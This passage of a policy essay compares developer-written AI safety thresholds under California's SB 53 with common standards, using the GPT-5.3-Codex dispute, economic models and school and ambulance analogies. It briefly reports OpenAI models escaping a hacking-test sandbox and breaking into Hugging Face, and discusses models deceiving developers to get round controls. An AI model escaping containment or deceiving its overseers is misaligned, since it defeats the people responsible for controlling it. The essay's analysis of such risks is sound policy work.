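Under SB 53, a large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation if the developer doesn't comply with its framework, makes misleading statements about its compliance or fails to submit a required report. The law doesn't set a shared capability threshold, so it has no penalty for crossing one without adequate safeguards.

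Suppose two companies have identical copies of Heron, which completes the 32-step attack in two runs out of ten. The first company's framework rates a model High after one success, and the second company's after five. The first company must rate its copy High and apply the safeguards it promised, and it breaks the law if it skips them. The second can release the same model without those safeguards, provided that it published its threshold and described its tests honestly. The more cautious company has taken on more legal risk. (American school-testing law once worked in a similar way, with each state defining its own pass mark.)

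A company can also reduce its legal risk by promising less. SB 53 discourages this a little by requiring a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the developer doesn't need anyone's approval for the change. The law also doesn't stop a company from keeping a stricter internal policy that the state can't enforce, which is close to what thezvi accuses Anthropic of doing.

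### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Five weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking it. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cyber capability at launch. The model's safety report, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), describes the rating as a precaution. The model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cyber tests, but OpenAI considers passing them necessary, not sufficient, for a definite High rating.

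OpenAI's framework lists several safeguards for a model rated High in cyber, including protection against misalignment before the company uses the model internally on a large scale. The Midas Project, a watchdog, alleged that OpenAI hadn't put this protection in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

OpenAI replied that the safeguard is needed only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a sequence of actions long enough for something like a cyberattack. OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated this ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and promised to clarify its intended meaning.

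The text gives some support to both sides. The column of required safeguards lists protection against misalignment unconditionally. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the column beside it, where the text explains why High cyber capability is dangerous. But under a separate table, long-range autonomy calls for a misalignment report if a model is also rated High in any category. That entry would be partly redundant if a High cyber rating were enough alone. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, written in April 2025, long before anyone had a stake in the answer, concluded that High cyber capability "probably" triggers misalignment safeguards. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

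Even on OpenAI's reading, the company had to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It admitted that it had no robust test for this, and it relied instead on substitute tests and the judgement of internal experts. The system card also reports that CAISI, a US government testing centre, saw the model keep making progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. The result makes it less safe to assume that the model lacked long-range autonomy, although it does not meet the framework's definition, which covers a complete attack, including any deception of people that the attack depends on.

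If the Midas Project's reading is right, OpenAI would have difficulty showing that it complied. It was monitoring its own staff's use of the model, but said in the system card that this would not be adequate for the misalignment report its framework describes. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement about compliance if the company made it reasonably and in good faith. It has no similar excuse for failing to follow the framework, so OpenAI's sincere belief about what it had meant by the framework might be a better defence for its public statements than for its conduct.

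The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because the law only requires a company to choose its own safety plan and be honest about it, and lets the company change the plan when necessary.

A regulator could have drafted a common rule that was just as ambiguous, but it could then have clarified the rule for every developer at once, and OpenAI's account of its own intent would have mattered little. Under SB 53, a court would have to interpret a document that OpenAI wrote for itself, and the ruling might not help much in judging Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

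### What the harm definition leaves unreported

The harm definition also affects which incidents a developer must report. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. California requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the breach didn't qualify. Most kinds of incident count only if they involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and a stolen password or a breached database is none of these.

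The law covers models that deceive their own developer to get round its controls, and it exempts such deception only during a test designed to elicit it. This exemption is narrower than KQED's description, which says the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so a lawyer could argue that an escape from the test environment wasn't exempt. The lawyer would still have to show that the models had deceived OpenAI and that this had materially increased catastrophic risk.

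A month later, OpenAI asked California to extend the law, which it had lobbied against in 2025. It wanted the state to require monitoring of models during training and testing, and stronger security throughout development, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors that can't afford them, but might also be necessary.

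OpenAI's proposal would standardise some safeguards without standardising ratings. If every covered model needs monitoring, a developer can't avoid it by rating a model lower. But developers of fairly harmless models would have to pay for monitoring too.

### Federal proposals in the United States

Congress had not passed a federal AI law by mid-October 2026 and was out of session until after the midterm elections. The main bill in the House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), dates from 23 July. It would set national standards for transparency, independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill sorts developers into tiers by size, and its coverage depends on how much a company spends on AI research and development. Two large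 developers in the same tier could therefore have the same audit and reporting duties even if one's models were much more dangerous than the other's. The sponsors' summary does not mention a common capability threshold.

Anthropic has been pitching a draft bill to lawmakers. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes a limit with the same numbers as California's: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damages. California uses those numbers to help determine what a developer must assess and report. Anthropic's draft would let the government use them to block a model if the risk was foreseeable and imminent and came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

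Under the bill, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess developers and their models. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it, and the department could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model. The bill would override certain state laws, including California's. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

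This would take an important decision away from the developer, since an outsider's finding could lead to a suspension. But deciding whether a risk is "imminent" requires a judgement about probability and timing, and none of the reported terms specifies which test result would qualify. One evaluator might consider Heron's two successes in ten an imminent risk, while another might want evidence that criminals were preparing to use the model. Evaluators applying a common harm limit could disagree a good deal unless they also shared a test.

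Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, comes closer to proposing common definitions. Her plan, published on 7 October, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, write risk-based standards for AI systems capable of catastrophic harm. Government and independent experts would test models continuously, and auditors would verify that developers met the federal safeguards before releasing a model, MeriTalk reports. Companies would have to meet standards they hadn't written. The plan is an outline for legislation, and much would depend on whether the agency set thresholds or only described a good process for setting them.

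A White House executive order of June 2026 concerns "covered frontier models", and the benchmark that decides which models qualify is reportedly classified. A secret benchmark can be the same for everyone, and it is harder for developers to train a model to do badly on a test they haven't seen. But outsiders can't check whether officials apply it evenly, and developers can't tell in advance whether their next model will qualify.

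### Australia, China and the Paris call

On 10 November 2026 the Australian government announced that it would legislate mandatory protections for frontier AI and propose a new regulator to enforce them. Companies would have to secure their models, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents quickly, publish safety frameworks and respond to updated standards. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government has not said what a "serious risk" is, or whether compute, capability or revenue will decide who is covered. The announcement also leaves open whether Australia will set common thresholds. A duty to publish a framework resembles California's approach, while a duty to follow updated standards would give the regulator a way to impose common thresholds.

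China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a guidance document from September 2025, proposes a common approach to grading risk, based on where people use an AI system, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is. The same model could have one grade in a hospital and another in a video game, so the grades would be hard to compare with OpenAI's or Anthropic's, which apply to the model itself. The framework doesn't bind developers as a statute would.

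The Paris call for AI safety and security contains the most explicit international promise of common definitions. Its signatories agreed to develop and follow common technical standards and to disclose what their frontier models can do. Six countries, including Canada and France, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, have signed. According to BetaKit, the United States, China, Google and Meta have not, and it is unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments. If the signatories do agree on a standard, it would make OpenAI's models comparable with Anthropic's, but not with Google DeepMind's unless Google also adopted it.

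## When should a uniform definition beat each developer's own judgement?

A uniform definition gives better ratings when it removes more error than it introduces. A developer that rates its own model can favour convenient answers, and its staff may judge two equivalent models differently. A common test limits both problems, but it measures only part of what makes a model dangerous, and developers will learn to stay below its threshold.

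### Comparing the errors

Statisticians often compare imperfect measurements by their mean squared error. They take the difference between each rating and the true level, square it, and average the results. Squaring makes a rating that is two levels out count four times as much as one that is one level out. For a rater with both bias and noise,

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

where noise is the standard deviation, a measure of how far ratings typically scatter around the rater's own average.

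The numbers in this example are invented, and the unit is the distance between neighbouring levels, such as High and Critical. Suppose developers rate their models 0.5 too low on average, with noise of 0.6. A common test has no average bias of its own, but it is an imperfect proxy, so it rates some models too high and others too low, by about 0.5. Gaming then lowers every rating by 0.3.

| Who or what sets the rating | Consistent error | Scatter | Mean squared error |
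|---|---|---|---|
| Developer with bias and noise | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.61 |
| Common test | 0.3 (gaming) | 0.5 (imperfect proxy) | 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 |
| Careful developer without bias | 0 | 0.3 | 0.09 |

The common test is much more accurate than the first developer's own judgement, but requiring the careful developer to use it too would nearly quadruple that developer's mean squared error.

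The choice depends on how noisy developers' ratings are, as well as on whether developers are honest. If the first developer eliminated its bias, its noise alone would still give an error of 0.36, slightly worse than the common test's 0.34. If the careful developer acquired a bias of half a level, its error would match the test's.

The comparison depends on the kind of proxy error. If the common test underestimates every model by 0.5, the proxy error and the gaming push in the same direction. They add before squaring, which gives 0.8² = 0.64, and the common test does worse. The table also leaves out chance variation from using a small number of runs. If that added noise of 0.3 to the common test, its error would rise to 0.43, still well below 0.61.

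Mean squared error penalizes overrating and underrating equally when the errors are of the same size. A regulator may weigh them differently, since overrating Heron delays a product while underrating it could lead to the release of a dangerous model without safeguards. Such a regulator would care more about ratings that are consistently too low than about ratings that scatter in both directions.

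### When everyone makes the same mistake

Suppose five developers each have a dangerous model, and each independently has a 10% chance of missing the danger. The chance that at least one misses it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If all five instead rely on one common test with a 10% chance of missing the danger, the chance of any miss falls to 10%, but if the test fails, all five developers miss it. The expected number of misses is 0.5 in both cases.

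A common test is better than separate judgement when a single mistake is enough to do the damage. A developer that publishes the weights of a dangerous model can't recall them, so the greater care of its four rivals hardly matters. Separate judgement is better when developers can correct one another. If each of the five has a one in ten chance of missing the danger and they test independently, the chance that all of them miss it is one in 100,000, and any developer that notices can warn the rest. With a common test, the chance that they all miss it is one in ten. Separate judgement is also better if defenders could cope with one unguarded model but not with five.

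Developers already make some of the same mistakes. Anterola and colleagues note that several companies have used a set of hacking puzzles called Cybench, on which models now score about 93%. A test that nearly every strong model passes can't be used to tell which of them is more dangerous, whoever runs it. The true chance of at least one miss is therefore probably between 10% and 41%.

A developer could also use the common test alongside its own. If a model escapes detection only when both tests miss the danger, and the two fail independently, the chance that at least one of the five models escapes is 0.1 × 0.41, or about 4%. Using both tests produces more false alarms, and the benefit disappears if developers stop looking once a model has passed the common test.

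### Rules and standards

A speed limit is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, an economic analysis of law, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by when someone decides what they require. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while what a standard requires is decided afterwards, when someone judges what a person did. California's limit of 10²⁶ operations is a rule, and its phrase "foreseeable and material risk" is a standard.

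A regulator writing a rule works out what counts as dangerous once, whereas under a standard each developer has to do it, and a court may have to do it again. A rule therefore saves more work when the same question comes up often and the answer stays the same for a while. Frontier AI meets neither condition well, because few developers would use the rule and capabilities change quickly, as the first completions of the 32-step exercise showed.

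But uncertainty has drawbacks too. OpenAI and its critics could disagree about the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex because nobody with authority had settled the meaning of the text in advance. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to follow the law when they can easily find out beforehand how it applies to them.

He also separates the timing of a law from its level of detail. A rule can be as detailed as its drafters like, which weakens the common complaint that rules catch harmless cases and miss harmful ones. A rule for the 32-step exercise could specify what happens when the simulated software crashes, or when the instructions accidentally contain a password. But each added clause takes effort to write and gives developers another boundary to argue about.

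### Delegating to a biased expert

The developer usually knows more about its model than the regulator does, but it also wants to sell the model. Economists study this as a problem of delegation, in which the regulator (the "principal") must decide how much freedom to give the developer (the "agent").

In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) compares a principal who lets an agent decide with one who asks for the agent's advice and then decides. An agent who only gives advice has a reason to slant it. The principal knows this and discounts the advice, so some of the agent's knowledge goes unused. Dessein shows that the principal should let the agent decide as long as their conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty.

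He also finds that keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme. This counts against the otherwise attractive compromise of letting the developer propose a rating and the regulator reject it. A developer that expects a veto may propose whatever rating the regulator will accept.

For frontier AI, both sides of Dessein's comparison are large. Regulators are very uncertain about new models, which favours delegation, and developers can gain a great deal from an early release, which favours control. Nobody has measured the two well enough to say which is larger. A good common test would strengthen the case for control by reducing the regulator's uncertainty. *Informational control and organizational design* shows that Dessein's result reverses if the principal can limit how precisely the expert knows the facts, but a regulator can hardly limit what a company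 knows about a model it built.

A common floor is a middle course between a uniform definition and each developer's own judgement. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) models a principal who commits to a set of permitted decisions and an agent who picks one. It finds that the best set is a continuous range when the agent's preferences are sufficiently close to the principal's. A common floor creates such a range, leaving the developer free to go above the floor, where it has the least temptation to abuse its freedom.

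A regulator might want to give trustworthy developers more freedom, but it doesn't know which ones they are. According to *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias*, the principal (here, the regulator) should set the same limit for everyone, provided that its losses grow steeply enough as decisions get worse. That condition suits catastrophic risks. Alonso, Gan and Hu, in *Robust Delegation*, judge each arrangement by its worst-case performance. They also favour letting the agent (here, the developer) choose from a continuous range when decisions lie on a single scale, but find that uncertainty about the agent's preferences can justify a wider range. The theory therefore supports having a common floor more firmly than setting it at any particular level.

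In most of these models, the agent already has the information. Ball and Gao (2024) consider an agent who must make an effort to get it, and find that removing some middle options can help because the agent can no longer stay ignorant and choose a compromise. A regulator could apply this by requiring a developer either to show that a model is below High or to treat it as Critical. Developers would have a strong reason to test thoroughly, but they could no longer give a model a High rating as a precaution.

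### Effort moves to what the test measures

A common test affects how developers spend their time as well as how they rate models. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study a worker with several tasks, some of which the employer can't measure. In the simplest case there are two tasks, and the worker's cost depends only on total effort:

cost = C(t₁ + t₂)

where t₁ and t₂ are the effort spent on each. Suppose the employer pays a₁ for each unit of effort on the first task and a₂ on the second. If a₁ is larger, the worker can move an hour from the second task to the first at no extra cost and earn more. The worker will therefore divide the time between them only if a₁ = a₂. If the employer can't measure the second task at all, a₂ is zero, and any bonus for the first draws effort away from the second.

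Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that a fixed wage can be better than a bonus even when the employer can measure the rewarded task well. The case for rewarding one activity gets weaker as the activities that compete with it become harder to measure. One of their examples is paying teachers by pupils' test scores, which critics feared would crowd out curiosity and writing. Pollock's *Teaching to the Test* quotes a study of such a scheme in Kenya, where teachers held more exam preparation sessions but did not attend school more often. Scores rose at first but fell back to about the comparison group's level by the end of the programme.

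Suppose Heron's developer has five safety researchers working on the standard cyberattack test and five looking for dangers that nobody has thought of. If the law penalises mistakes only on the standard test, managers have a reason to move people onto it. That might make the rating more accurate but leave the company knowing less about the model overall.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy is to put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. For example, an outside laboratory could run the common test, while the developer gave a separate team for open-ended research a budget that did not depend on the rating. A regulator could require the developer to have that team, even though it couldn't score the team's work.

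### Goodhart's law and bunching

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that statistical relationships tend to break down when authorities use them for control. Today, a model that completes the 32-step exercise may well be good at breaking into real networks. Once the exercise determines which models a company can sell, developers have a reason to make models fail it, and the result may no longer be good evidence of whether a model can break into real networks.

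The case for a uniform definition depends largely on how developers lower their scores. Education Next calls a measure well aligned if the actions that improve it also improve true performance in proportion. Removing Heron's attack skills in general would meet that standard, but training it to fail in one simulated network would not. In Education Next's example, schools all spend three weeks on test preparation that builds few lasting skills. If every school gains the same number of points, their ranking stays the same, although the scores exaggerate what pupils know. Likewise, if every developer uses gaming to lower its rating by 0.3 of a level, a customer can still tell which model is more dangerous. However, a safeguard that depends on a fixed threshold will still fail for models whose ratings drop below it.

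Gaming can leave a trace called bunching. Suppose the threshold for High were 20 steps of the exercise. Among many models, about as many should stop at 19 steps as at 20. If twelve stop at 19 and only one stops at 20, developers are probably aiming to stay just below the threshold. The pattern doesn't show whether they made the models safer or only changed the score, so an investigator would have to try the models on a different network. It could also take a long time to distinguish bunching from chance, because only a handful of new frontier models appear each year.

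Developers have the strongest incentive to stop just below a threshold when crossing it would greatly increase their obligations. A series of thresholds with smaller increases would weaken that incentive. Anterola and colleagues propose several cyber thresholds, though their purpose is to separate the ability to find flaws from the ability to carry out a whole attack. They prefer a yes-or-no test for the lowest threshold, partly because whether a model ever completes the exercise is harder to dispute than a chosen success rate. That simplicity is useful in court, but it also makes the threshold easy to avoid, because a developer only has to make sure that the model never finishes the exercise.

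### The race to the bottom

In a game between two developers, A and B, pressure to match a laxer rival can make both less careful than they would prefer to be.

Suppose two developers share a market worth 10, and each can set a strict or a lax threshold. If they choose the same threshold, each makes 5 in sales. If only one is lax, it releases earlier and takes 3 of its rival's sales. But each lax developer makes an accident more likely, which costs each company an expected 2 in lost trust and tighter regulation.

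| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **A is strict** | A earns 5, B earns 5 | A earns 0, B earns 6 |
| **A is lax** | A earns 6, B earns 0 | A earns 1, B earns 1 |

If B is strict, A earns 6 by being lax and 5 by being strict. If B is lax, A earns 1 by being lax and nothing by being strict. A should therefore be lax whatever B does, and the same goes for B. Both then earn 1, although they would each earn 5 if both were strict.

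The race happens because a lax developer gains 3 in sales and bears only 2 of the accident cost. If an early release shifted only 1 in sales, both developers would choose to be strict without any rule. This may be why competition doesn't always produce the weakest safeguards. Anthropic, for example, restricted Mythos Preview when no cyber threshold required it to. The game also leaves out harm to everyone else, so a choice that suits both developers can still be bad for the public.

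A common floor makes the lax choice illegal. In this example, any expected penalty above 1 is enough to make both developers strict. If inspectors catch one violation in four, the fine has to exceed 4. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of the large developers that bear most of the duties under its law, so in practice a floor might need much stronger penalties, or the power to stop a release.

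The common measure matters as much as the minimum. Anterola and colleagues point out that when nobody can compare developers' thresholds, developers can claim similar commitments but release on very different terms. If everyone measures in the same way, customers and regulators can see who is lax. This would help even before the minimum became binding, provided that customers and regulators cared enough to act on what they saw.

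The floor protects a developer only against rivals that the law covers. If B is outside the law and stays lax, A has to be strict and earns nothing. The expected cost of an accident is still half what it would be if both were lax, but A will probably lobby against the law because it has lost its sales.

### When the floor becomes the stopping point

A developer that is stricter than the common rule requires bears extra costs. Before the rule, it might have used its strictness to reassure customers. Once the rule is in place, every rival that complies can advertise that it meets the national standard, and customers may not pay for more. Company lawyers may also warn that a stricter promise is one more commitment the company could break.

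Suppose five developers rate a model High when it completes 10, 14, 18, 24 and 30 steps respectively, so the lowest threshold is the strictest. The average threshold is 19.2. If a rule caps thresholds at 20, the two laxest developers have to move down to 20, and the average falls to 16.4. But if the three stricter developers relax to 20 as well, the average rises to 20, which is slightly laxer than before the rule, even though the laxest threshold has dropped from 30 to 20. That outcome may be good if one careless release is enough for a catastrophe, but it may be bad if society depends on a few cautious developers to discover dangers early and warn the others.

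A common floor could discourage developers from treating a model more cautiously than the floor requires. GPT-5.3-Codex averaged about 11 steps of the exercise and did not complete it in any of its ten runs, so it would not have triggered the floor that Anterola and colleagues propose. OpenAI treated it as High anyway. Under a common floor OpenAI could still have done so, but a manager who opposed the decision would have had a good argument, because the law's test did not require it.

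A regulator could reduce the problem by publishing how far each developer exceeds the floor, and by raising the floor when stricter practice proves affordable. Neither would be possible if the rule replaced developers' own definitions.

### What the precedents can test

Other fields provide partial tests of these ideas. If competition biases local definitions, American states that set their own pass marks for schools should have drifted towards easier ones. If uniform definitions remove that bias, transplant centres should have stopped exaggerating their patients' urgency once they all had to use the same criteria. If Goodhart's law is a serious problem, ambulance response times should have clustered just inside their target, and banks with common risk rules should have shifted effort to whatever the rules left open.

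The case for uniformity also depends on different people getting similar answers from the same scale. Software-vulnerability scores can test this, because several raters can score the same flaw. The case for local judgement depends on people with discretion using knowledge that improves their decisions. If they do, taking away their discretion should make outcomes worse. Criminal sentencing can test this, because there is a long record of judges gaining and losing discretion.

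Calculating any of these errors requires some evidence of the true level. Transplant researchers can find out which patients died while waiting, and lenders eventually learn which borrowers defaulted. There may never be a comparable record for a catastrophic AI risk. If safeguards prevent a disaster, nobody can easily tell whether the model's rating was accurate or too cautious.

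## What happens when a rating is required but each rater writes the definition?

California's SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice require AI developers to assess their models against thresholds that the developers write themselves. Two public services have been rated in a similar way. American states had to report how many pupils were "proficient" in reading and maths, but each state chose its own pass mark. English ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes, but each service decided which calls were life-threatening. In both cases the ratings were hard to compare, and some of the reported progress came from relabelling. But the states did not all settle on the easiest pass mark, and many ambulances did reach patients faster.

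### One word, fifty pass marks

Under the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001, states had until 2014 to get all their pupils up to "proficient" on state tests. A state could get closer to that goal by teaching better or by making "proficient" easier to reach.

The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), a federal agency, compares states' pass marks using the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a test taken by samples of pupils in every state. For example, if 70% of a state's pupils pass the state test, and the top 70% of its pupils on NAEP score 241 or more, then the state's pass mark is equivalent to 241 on the NAEP scale (Yee and Cramer, 2026, *Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto the NAEP Scales*).

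This makes it possible to tell an easier test from better teaching. Suppose that two years later 80% of pupils pass the state test but the state's NAEP scores haven't changed. With a typical spread of scores, the NAEP equivalent falls to about 230, so the pass mark has become easier to reach. If pupils had improved at everything both tests measure, their NAEP scores would have risen too, and the equivalent would have stayed near 241.

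The method is approximate because a state test and NAEP may not cover quite the same skills. The technical notes to NCES's *Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto the NAEP Scales* (2026) flag a result as unreliable when this mismatch accounts for more than half of the total variation.

*Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto NAEP Scales* (Bandeira de Mello, Blankenship and McLaughlin, 2009) found that in 2007 the proficiency standards of the five strictest states and the five most lenient were 29 to 30 points apart on the NAEP scale. That is nearly one standard deviation in pupils' scores, and about the distance between NAEP's "Basic" and "Proficient" levels. In grade 4 reading (ages nine and ten), 31 states called pupils proficient at scores below NAEP's Basic level.

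About 70% of the variation in states' pass rates was associated with how hard their pass marks were. The method guarantees some association, because a state with average pupils and a high pass rate must have an easy pass mark. Even so, a parent comparing two states' pass rates would have learned more about the pass marks than about the schools.

### Did states lower their marks?

If pressure to look good had driven the states' choices, their pass marks should have fallen as the 2014 deadline approached. The table counts what happened to pass marks when states substantially changed their tests. Each case is one state's pass mark in one subject and grade, so a state can count up to four times. The first row sums separate counts by Bandeira de Mello and colleagues, and the other two come from Bandeira de Mello (2011), *Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto NAEP Scales*.

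| Period | Cases with a changed test | Pass mark fell | No clear change | Pass mark rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 to 2007 | 58 | 26 | 20 | 12 |
| 2007 to 2009 | 34 | 5 | 8 | 21 |
| 2005 to 2009 | 79 | 40 | 14 | 25 |

Pass marks fell about twice as often as they rose in the first two years, and then rose about four times as often as they fell. *Education Week* overstated the early decline when it first reported that a majority of states had made their standards less rigorous. The corrected article, *NCES Finds States Lowered ‘Proficiency’ Bar* (Viadero, 2009), says this happened in nearly half the cases where a state changed its test. In most states that kept the same test, pass marks did not change significantly.

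So some states drifted towards easier marks, but not all did, and the drift later reversed. One possible reason for the reversal is that outsiders could now see which states were lenient. In June 2007, NCES's commissioner announced a comparison of the states' marks in *Mapping 2005 State Proficiency Standards onto the NAEP Scales* (Schneider, 2007). The timing fits this explanation, but it doesn't show that embarrassment caused the reversal.

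States could also report progress that NAEP did not confirm, without changing their tests. Forty states had comparable tests in 2007 and 2009. In 22 to 26 of them, depending on the subject and grade, the change in the state pass rate differed significantly from the change on NAEP, and the state's results usually looked better.

This does not necessarily mean that anyone cheated, because teaching to the test can have the same effect. Either way, fixing the pass mark alone would not have made the reported gains reliable.

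### What shared standards changed

From 2010, most states adopted the Common Core, shared expectations for what pupils should learn in reading and maths. The states kept control of their own pass marks, although some joined a consortium with a common test.

Pass marks then rose sharply. Education Next's *After Common Core, States Set Rigorous Standards* reports that 45 states raised their pass marks after 2011. Salisbury Post's *Study* (2016), a newspaper account of the same research, says that 36 states raised their standards between 2013 and 2015 and five lowered them. The Common Core probably helped, but it can't be the whole explanation, because pass marks had already begun to rise between 2007 and 2009.

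The states' pass marks also moved closer together in grade 4 reading. The gap between the strictest and most lenient states shrank from 76 points in 2013 to 38 in 2019, then widened to 49 in 2022, according to Yee and Cramer. Of the 48 states with figures for all three years, 26 had pass marks below NAEP Basic in 2013, one in 2019 and two in 2022. But in grade 8 maths (ages 13 and 14), the gap was about as wide in 2022 as in 2013.

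Shared expectations therefore did not give "proficient" a shared meaning. In 2022, a pupil scoring about 200 in reading on the NAEP scale would have met the standard in Virginia (193) or Iowa (197), but not in any other state with reading figures. Massachusetts and Rhode Island had the strictest standard, at 242.

States that used the same test and the same pass mark were much closer. Seven of them used the Smarter Balanced Assessment Consortium's full reading test in 2022, and their grade 4 equivalents ranged only from 221 to 228. The remaining seven-point range must come from sampling, differences in teaching and the imperfect match between the two tests. Seven states would normally have a narrower range than 48 states, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference between seven points and 49.

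NCES's *2024 preliminary findings* show that most states' pass marks are still at the NAEP Basic level. Only two states had grade 4 reading pass marks at the NAEP Proficient level, down from six in 2022. Part of the fall may be due to the simpler method used for the preliminary figures.

States rated proficiency more candidly when they raised their pass marks, but there is little sign that the higher pass marks improved schools. In Education Next's *Despite retreat from Common Core, states set high proficiency standards for students*, Hamlin and Peterson studied the 2017 pass marks and found no link between higher expectations and learning gains, though they thought it might be too early to see one. In PBS's *Has common core achievement reached its peak?* (2016), Tom Loveless of the Brookings Institution suggests that any effect of the Common Core on achievement may already have peaked and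 tapered off.

If the rating is meant to tell parents how well their children read, a stricter mark can be worth having even when nobody learns more. The record on improving schools is disappointing.

### Eight minutes, by whose clock?

England introduced its eight-minute ambulance response target in 1996, to be met by March 2001. It applied to "category A" calls, emergencies that might be immediately life-threatening. At first, services faced only minor consequences for missing it. From 2002 to 2005, however, the government gave each ambulance service an annual rating of zero to three stars. A service that reached fewer than 65% of category A calls in time got no stars, and its chief executive might lose their job.

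The number of ambulance services reported to have met the target rose from three of 32 in 2000–01 to 26 of 31 four years later (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009, *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*).

Ambulance services did not agree on what they were measuring. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that some put fewer than 10% of their emergency calls in category A and others more than 50%. Patients' needs are unlikely to have differed that much between regions. The official rules started the clock once the call-taker had established the details of the call. That moment was open to interpretation, and services recorded it differently.

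Local control over call categories made relabelling easy. Suppose an ambulance service puts 300 emergency calls in category A and reaches 195 of them in time, which is 65%. If it then downgrades 40 of the late calls to category B, its rate rises to 195 out of 260, or 75%, although no ambulance has arrived sooner.

Staff at many services alleged that this was happening. The Commission for Health Improvement, the inspectorate at the time, found hard evidence of it only once. In 2006, after whistle-blowers came forward, a government audit found that six of 31 services had failed to record response times accurately. Some had started the clock late, and some had changed a call's category after the job.

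### Altered times and faster ambulances

There is stronger evidence that staff altered the recorded times. Inspectors found that about a third of services had "corrected" some times, and several showed a sudden drop or a spike in responses at exactly eight minutes. To test for this, the inspectors fitted a trend to the responses between seven and eight minutes, then compared the number it predicted between eight and nine with the number recorded. Where the break was significant, the recorded number was usually outside the range expected by chance.

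One service's recorded times spiked at every whole minute. This was the result of sloppy record-keeping rather than gaming, since staff had entered many of the times by hand and rounded them. An inspector who looked only at the spike at eight minutes might have unfairly accused them of gaming.

The inspectors estimated that the most dramatic corrections had improved a service's result by at most 6%. Bevan and Hamblin compare this with improvements of up to 20% since 1999, and conclude that the star ratings produced substantial real gains. Bevan and Hood, however, point out that nobody systematically audited the figures, and say the extent of genuine improvement is unknown.

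Bevan and Hamblin's argument is the more convincing one, at least on response times. Their 6% covers only altered times, not generous categorisation of calls or clocks started late, but lax definitions alone could explain a rise only if services had become steadily laxer. There are also signs of real improvement. London raised its result from 40% to 75.1% with a plan to improve the service, and Essex hired staff and bought vehicles. Wales and Scotland had the same target without public star ratings, and both were still reaching fewer than 60% of category A calls in time in the mid-2000s.

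Some of the gain came from serving other patients less well. Services had to reach 95% of their less urgent calls within 14 minutes in towns or 19 in the country, a standard that counted for less in the star ratings. The number of services that met this standard fell from 13 in 2000–01 to seven in 2004–05. Inspectors also heard allegations that some services had moved ambulances out of rural areas because they could reach more calls within eight minutes from a town.

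A faster response also does not necessarily mean that more patients survive. The government had claimed that meeting the target could save up to 1,800 lives a year among people under 75 having heart attacks. Bevan and Hamblin examine this claim using a Scottish study in which about 6% of cardiac-arrest patients whom crews reached within 14 minutes survived to leave hospital. The researchers estimated that reaching them in eight or five minutes would raise this to between 8% and 10%. Reaching a patient several minutes sooner could therefore matter a great deal, whereas changing 8:01 to 7:59 on a form does nothing for the patient. The star ratings did not include survival, so they could not be used to distinguish between the two.

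Exposure didn't reliably stop ambulance services from altering records either. Inspectors had identified Wiltshire's service as one of the worst offenders. Auditors later found that its control-room staff had changed the times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006, up to three years after the inspectors' report.

### A common clock, then new categories

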